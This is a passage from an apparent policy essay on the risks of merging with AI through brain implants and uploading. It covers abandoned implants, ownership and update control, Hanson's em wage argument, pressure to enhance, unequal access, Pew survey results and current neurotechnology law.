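When NeuroVista failed, Leggett had to give up an implant that worked. Second Sight's customers kept theirs, but a broken wire could end their artificial sight for good, and a dead implant can interfere with an MRI scan. Neither company meant to harm its patients. Some supporters of merging hope to live for several centuries, and a merger that is safe only while a start-up stays solvent is a poor basis for such a life.

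### Who owns a part of somebody's mind?

The legal principle that no one may own another person's body emerged from the abolition of slavery. Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, want courts to apply it to implants that have become part of the person, including the AI that runs them. They fear that otherwise there could be "app stores" for the brain, with a monthly subscription for each ability. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* similarly argues from the extended mind thesis that if an implant is part of someone's mind, the human right that protects the mind from interference could also protect the implant.

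A right of this kind would have strengthened Leggett's position. She had agreed to take part in an experiment before the device felt like part of her, and *Consent in flux* argues that such a change undermines the earlier consent. But if every sponsor had to maintain experimental devices for life, few small companies would run trials, and Leggett might never have received an implant.

Argus users were free to keep their implants, but even owning them wouldn't have enabled them to make spare parts or rewrite the software. They needed someone with the knowledge and money to maintain the implants, and a duty to do so. A government could require companies to set aside money for maintenance before the first operation, and to deposit their designs and code with a third party who would release them if the company failed.

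Control over updates matters as much as ownership. Doctors gave one woman with severe depression a stimulator that reads her brain activity and acts only when the activity crosses a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and if the manufacturer changed it overnight, her mood might change too, and she might look for the reason in her own life. People who control machines with their brains already tend to blame themselves for errors. *Consent in flux* describes a study of nine such users, one of whom got cross with himself after a wrong command because he thought he hadn't concentrated. Tampering may be harder to notice when a device fits its owner well.

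Companies will also want the data. Bublitz and colleagues report that Synchron, which makes the implant that sits in a blood vessel, hopes for "population-level neural data collection" to train AI. Users have little control over what an electrode picks up, and some of it may concern unconscious processes.

The table shows how these dangers grow with the depth of the merger.

| Form of merger | If the company closes | If someone changes the software |
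|---|---|---|
| AI tool | You lose a tool and find another | You get different answers |
| Implant that reads the brain | You lose an ability, and may need surgery | Your commands may go wrong |
| Implant that writes to the brain | Symptoms may return | Your moods or sensations may change |
| Gradual replacement | Parts of your brain may stop working | Your thinking may change |
| Uploading | You stop, unless somebody else runs you | Your memories, wishes and character may change |

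An upload would be in the weakest position. Whoever ran its computer could pause it, slow it down, copy it, or replace it with an earlier version after a disagreement. It could leave only if the computer's owner let it transfer its file and it had another computer to run on. Torres is right to ask who will own the computers on which digital minds exist. Unless uploads owned those computers or had rights that courts would enforce, their survival would depend on the owners' goodwill.

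### What cheap copying would do to wages

An upload would presumably have to pay for its own electricity. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how it might earn the money in *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for a brain emulation. He assumes that uploads arrive before designed AI can do most human jobs, and that governments don't regulate them much. His main argument runs:

1. It is cheap to copy an upload together with all its skills.
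2. As long as a worker's wage is higher than the cost of running a copy, someone can profit by making another copy.
3. Each extra copy competes for the same work and pushes the wage down.
4. So wages fall until they only just cover the cost of running a copy.

Suppose that a million programmers earn $50 an hour, that doubling their number halves the wage, and that running an upload costs 50 cents an hour. Employers will keep adding copies until there are 100 million programmers earning 50 cents each. The total wage bill is still $50 million an hour, but all of it now pays for hardware and power. A biological programmer would have to work for 50 cents an hour to compete, which is too little to buy food.

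A shortage of people willing to live like this wouldn't stop the process, because copies of one excellent, willing programmer could fill every post. Hanson expects most uploads to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. Many would be "spurs", copies made for a task lasting a few hours and then ended or retired to a much slower speed. If an upload asked for a pay rise, her employer could switch her off and start a copy saved before she thought of asking.

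Hanson doesn't regard this as hell. Employers would choose people who enjoy work, and luxuries in virtual reality would cost very little. Biological humans would no longer earn wages, but those who owned land or shares could become rich as the economy grew. Those who owned nothing would need charity or a state pension.

The argument is convincing if one accepts its assumptions, but a government could change the second step by giving each upload a veto over copies of itself or limiting the number of copies. Such rules would need to hold nearly everywhere, since a country that allowed unrestricted copying could undercut the rest.

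The order in which the technologies arrive is a bigger problem for Hanson's forecast. If the AI forecasters are even roughly right, designed AI will be able to do most jobs long before anyone can upload a human. Nobody would pay an upload more than it costs to have an AI do the same work. Uploads would have even less bargaining power than Hanson predicted, and most would have to live on savings or public support.

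### Could anyone refuse?

A merger can be legally voluntary and still hard to refuse. Bublitz and colleagues compare enhancement at work to doping in sport, where athletes risk their health because their rivals do.

Suppose two equally good employees want a promotion worth $100,000. An implant costs $10,000 and guarantees that its owner will beat anyone without one. If neither gets an implant, each has an even chance, worth $50,000 on average. If only one does, she gains $90,000 and her colleague gets nothing. So both get implants, the chances are even again, and each gains $40,000 on average. Both would be better off if implants were unavailable, but neither can do better by refusing alone.

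Real enhancements might do more than change who gets promoted. A surgeon who made fewer mistakes would help her patients, and if implants raised each employee's pay by $20,000, both would end up $10,000 better off. This strengthens the case for implants, but someone who doesn't want brain surgery still loses the promotion. A law against asking staff about their implants would help her very little, because her employer could still promote whoever gets the most done.

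There is no such pressure to merge yet, since present implants give a healthy person almost no advantage. US Air Force pilots have faced similar pressure to take drugs. In the early 2000s, they signed forms saying they took amphetamines on long missions voluntarily, but commanders could ground a pilot who declined. Pressure to merge could also come from fear. If a government came to believe Musk's argument that merging protects us from AI, it might treat people who refused as a danger to everyone else, much as some governments have treated those who refuse vaccines.

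Ray Kurzweil has given two accounts of how people who refuse to merge would fare. In a 2001 essay for the website Edge, he predicted that biological people would see the machines as "transcendent servants" that met every human need using a tiny fraction of their mental output. But Torres quotes him as saying that if you choose not to upgrade, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". Though this sounds like a threat, it may only mean that people who turn down life extension will die at the usual age while everyone else goes on living and voting.

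The two predictions are compatible. If both are right, people who stay biological would live comfortably but have very little influence. According to Kurzweil, they wouldn't even notice most of what was going on. Someone who minds being governed by others could reasonably see this as a serious drawback to keeping their own brain.

People might also find it hard to know when to refuse. Kurzweil expects us to reach the singularity through many small steps that each seem harmless. When an imagined questioner raises the objections of religious leaders and ordinary people, he answers that there were objections to the plough too. But, as Leggett discovered, someone whose brain has come to depend on an implant can't go back as easily as a farmer could sell a plough.

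### Would the rich keep it for themselves?

Torres thinks that most of us will never get the chance to refuse, because the "tech oligarchs" will not let the masses join them. Torres's evidence is that billionaires live in gated communities, build bunkers and want to go to Mars. Torres also cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who sees uploading as the ultimate escape from a world the rich are destroying.

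This shows that some rich people like to live apart, but not that they would turn away paying customers. Most of their fortunes come from selling things to as many people as possible. Musk said in 2020 that he wanted to get the price of a Neuralink implant, including surgery, down to a few thousand dollars. Altman plans to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

The best-known defence of such promises comes from Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?* New technologies, he says, are at first expensive and work badly, so the rich pay to test them. Later they work well and cost almost nothing, as mobile phones showed. He reckons that the price of information technology halves every year. After n years, something that costs P today would cost

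P / 2ⁿ

At that rate, thirty years would bring the $8.6 trillion cost of mapping a human brain down to about $8,000.

Brain surgery isn't an information technology, so its price may not fall the way the price of computing has. Cochlear implants have been on sale in the United States since the 1980s, and one still costs tens of thousands of dollars with the operation. An upload would also have to keep paying for computing, and it would lose consciousness if it couldn't.

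The delay also matters, even if it lasts only a few years. Kurzweil expected the gap between the first buyers and everyone else to shrink to two or three years by about 2025. If merged minds were much more capable, the first buyers could use those years to acquire the companies and computers that later customers would depend on. Torres may therefore be right to worry about who would be in charge, even if wrong about who would be allowed in.

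### How many people want it?

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately (*AI and Human Enhancement*, 2022). Most (78 per cent) said they would not want one, and 20 per cent said they would. Only 13 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56 per cent thought it would be bad. But 77 per cent favoured implants that help paralysed people move.

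Pew had asked a similar question in 2016, when 32 per cent wanted an implant. The wording changed, so the fall may not reflect a change in opinion, but there is no sign that people were warming to the idea. Both surveys came before Neuralink's first human patient and before chatbots became common, and neither covered uploading.

People who answer a survey about an imaginary device don't know its risks, its price, or, what may matter most, whether their colleagues will have one. If a fifth of American adults, about 50 million people, got implants that worked, the rest would be under pressure to get them too, and no survey has yet covered how people would choose in that situation.

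### What the law covers

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, the first global ethical standard for devices that measure or alter the nervous system. It urges governments to protect mental privacy, give people fair access to treatments and prevent misuse by employers (CADE, *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*). It also gives guidance on consent and on protecting children (MIT Media Lab, *Ethics of neurotechnology*). But it is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*). Bublitz and colleagues add that the negotiators could not agree about enhancement, the use that matters most for merging.

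A few binding laws protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data its headset had recorded from a former senator. In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have added neural data to their privacy laws, and Connecticut's change took effect in July 2026. The state laws differ considerably. Colorado's covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone, so it may not cover a company that uses the data to learn what a customer is feeling.

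Regulators have done less about the devices themselves, except those for medical use. Since 2022 the European Union has put non-medical brain stimulators worn outside the head in its highest risk class, but it postponed rules for implanted ones. China's 2024 guidelines allow research on enhancement and call for moderation. Bublitz and colleagues reviewed the rules in October 2025 and found no country that clearly and specifically regulates non-medical implants. American doctors are generally allowed to use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not approved, so a healthy person might one day get a medical implant from a willing surgeon.

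Bublitz and colleagues propose to keep non-medical implants off the market until each has passed a "Mental Impact Assessment". Researchers would test how a device affects thought and feeling in realistic use, partly through long interviews like Gilbert's, and would keep watching for harm after it went on sale. Children could not have these implants. Bublitz and colleagues accept that developing the assessment may take years and that moratoria have a mixed record. An adult might object that the risk is theirs to take. That objection will become stronger if implants ever offer healthy people something worth having, but for now they would lose very little under a moratorium.

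It would not have helped Leggett, because her implant was medical and did what its makers intended. None of these rules guarantees that someone will maintain an implant after its maker fails, or protects an employee who loses a promotion to a colleague with a chip. They protect an upload even less. California defines neural data as information from measuring a consumer's nervous system. An upload doesn't have a nervous system, so a company could read every thought in an uploaded mind without collecting neural data under that definition.
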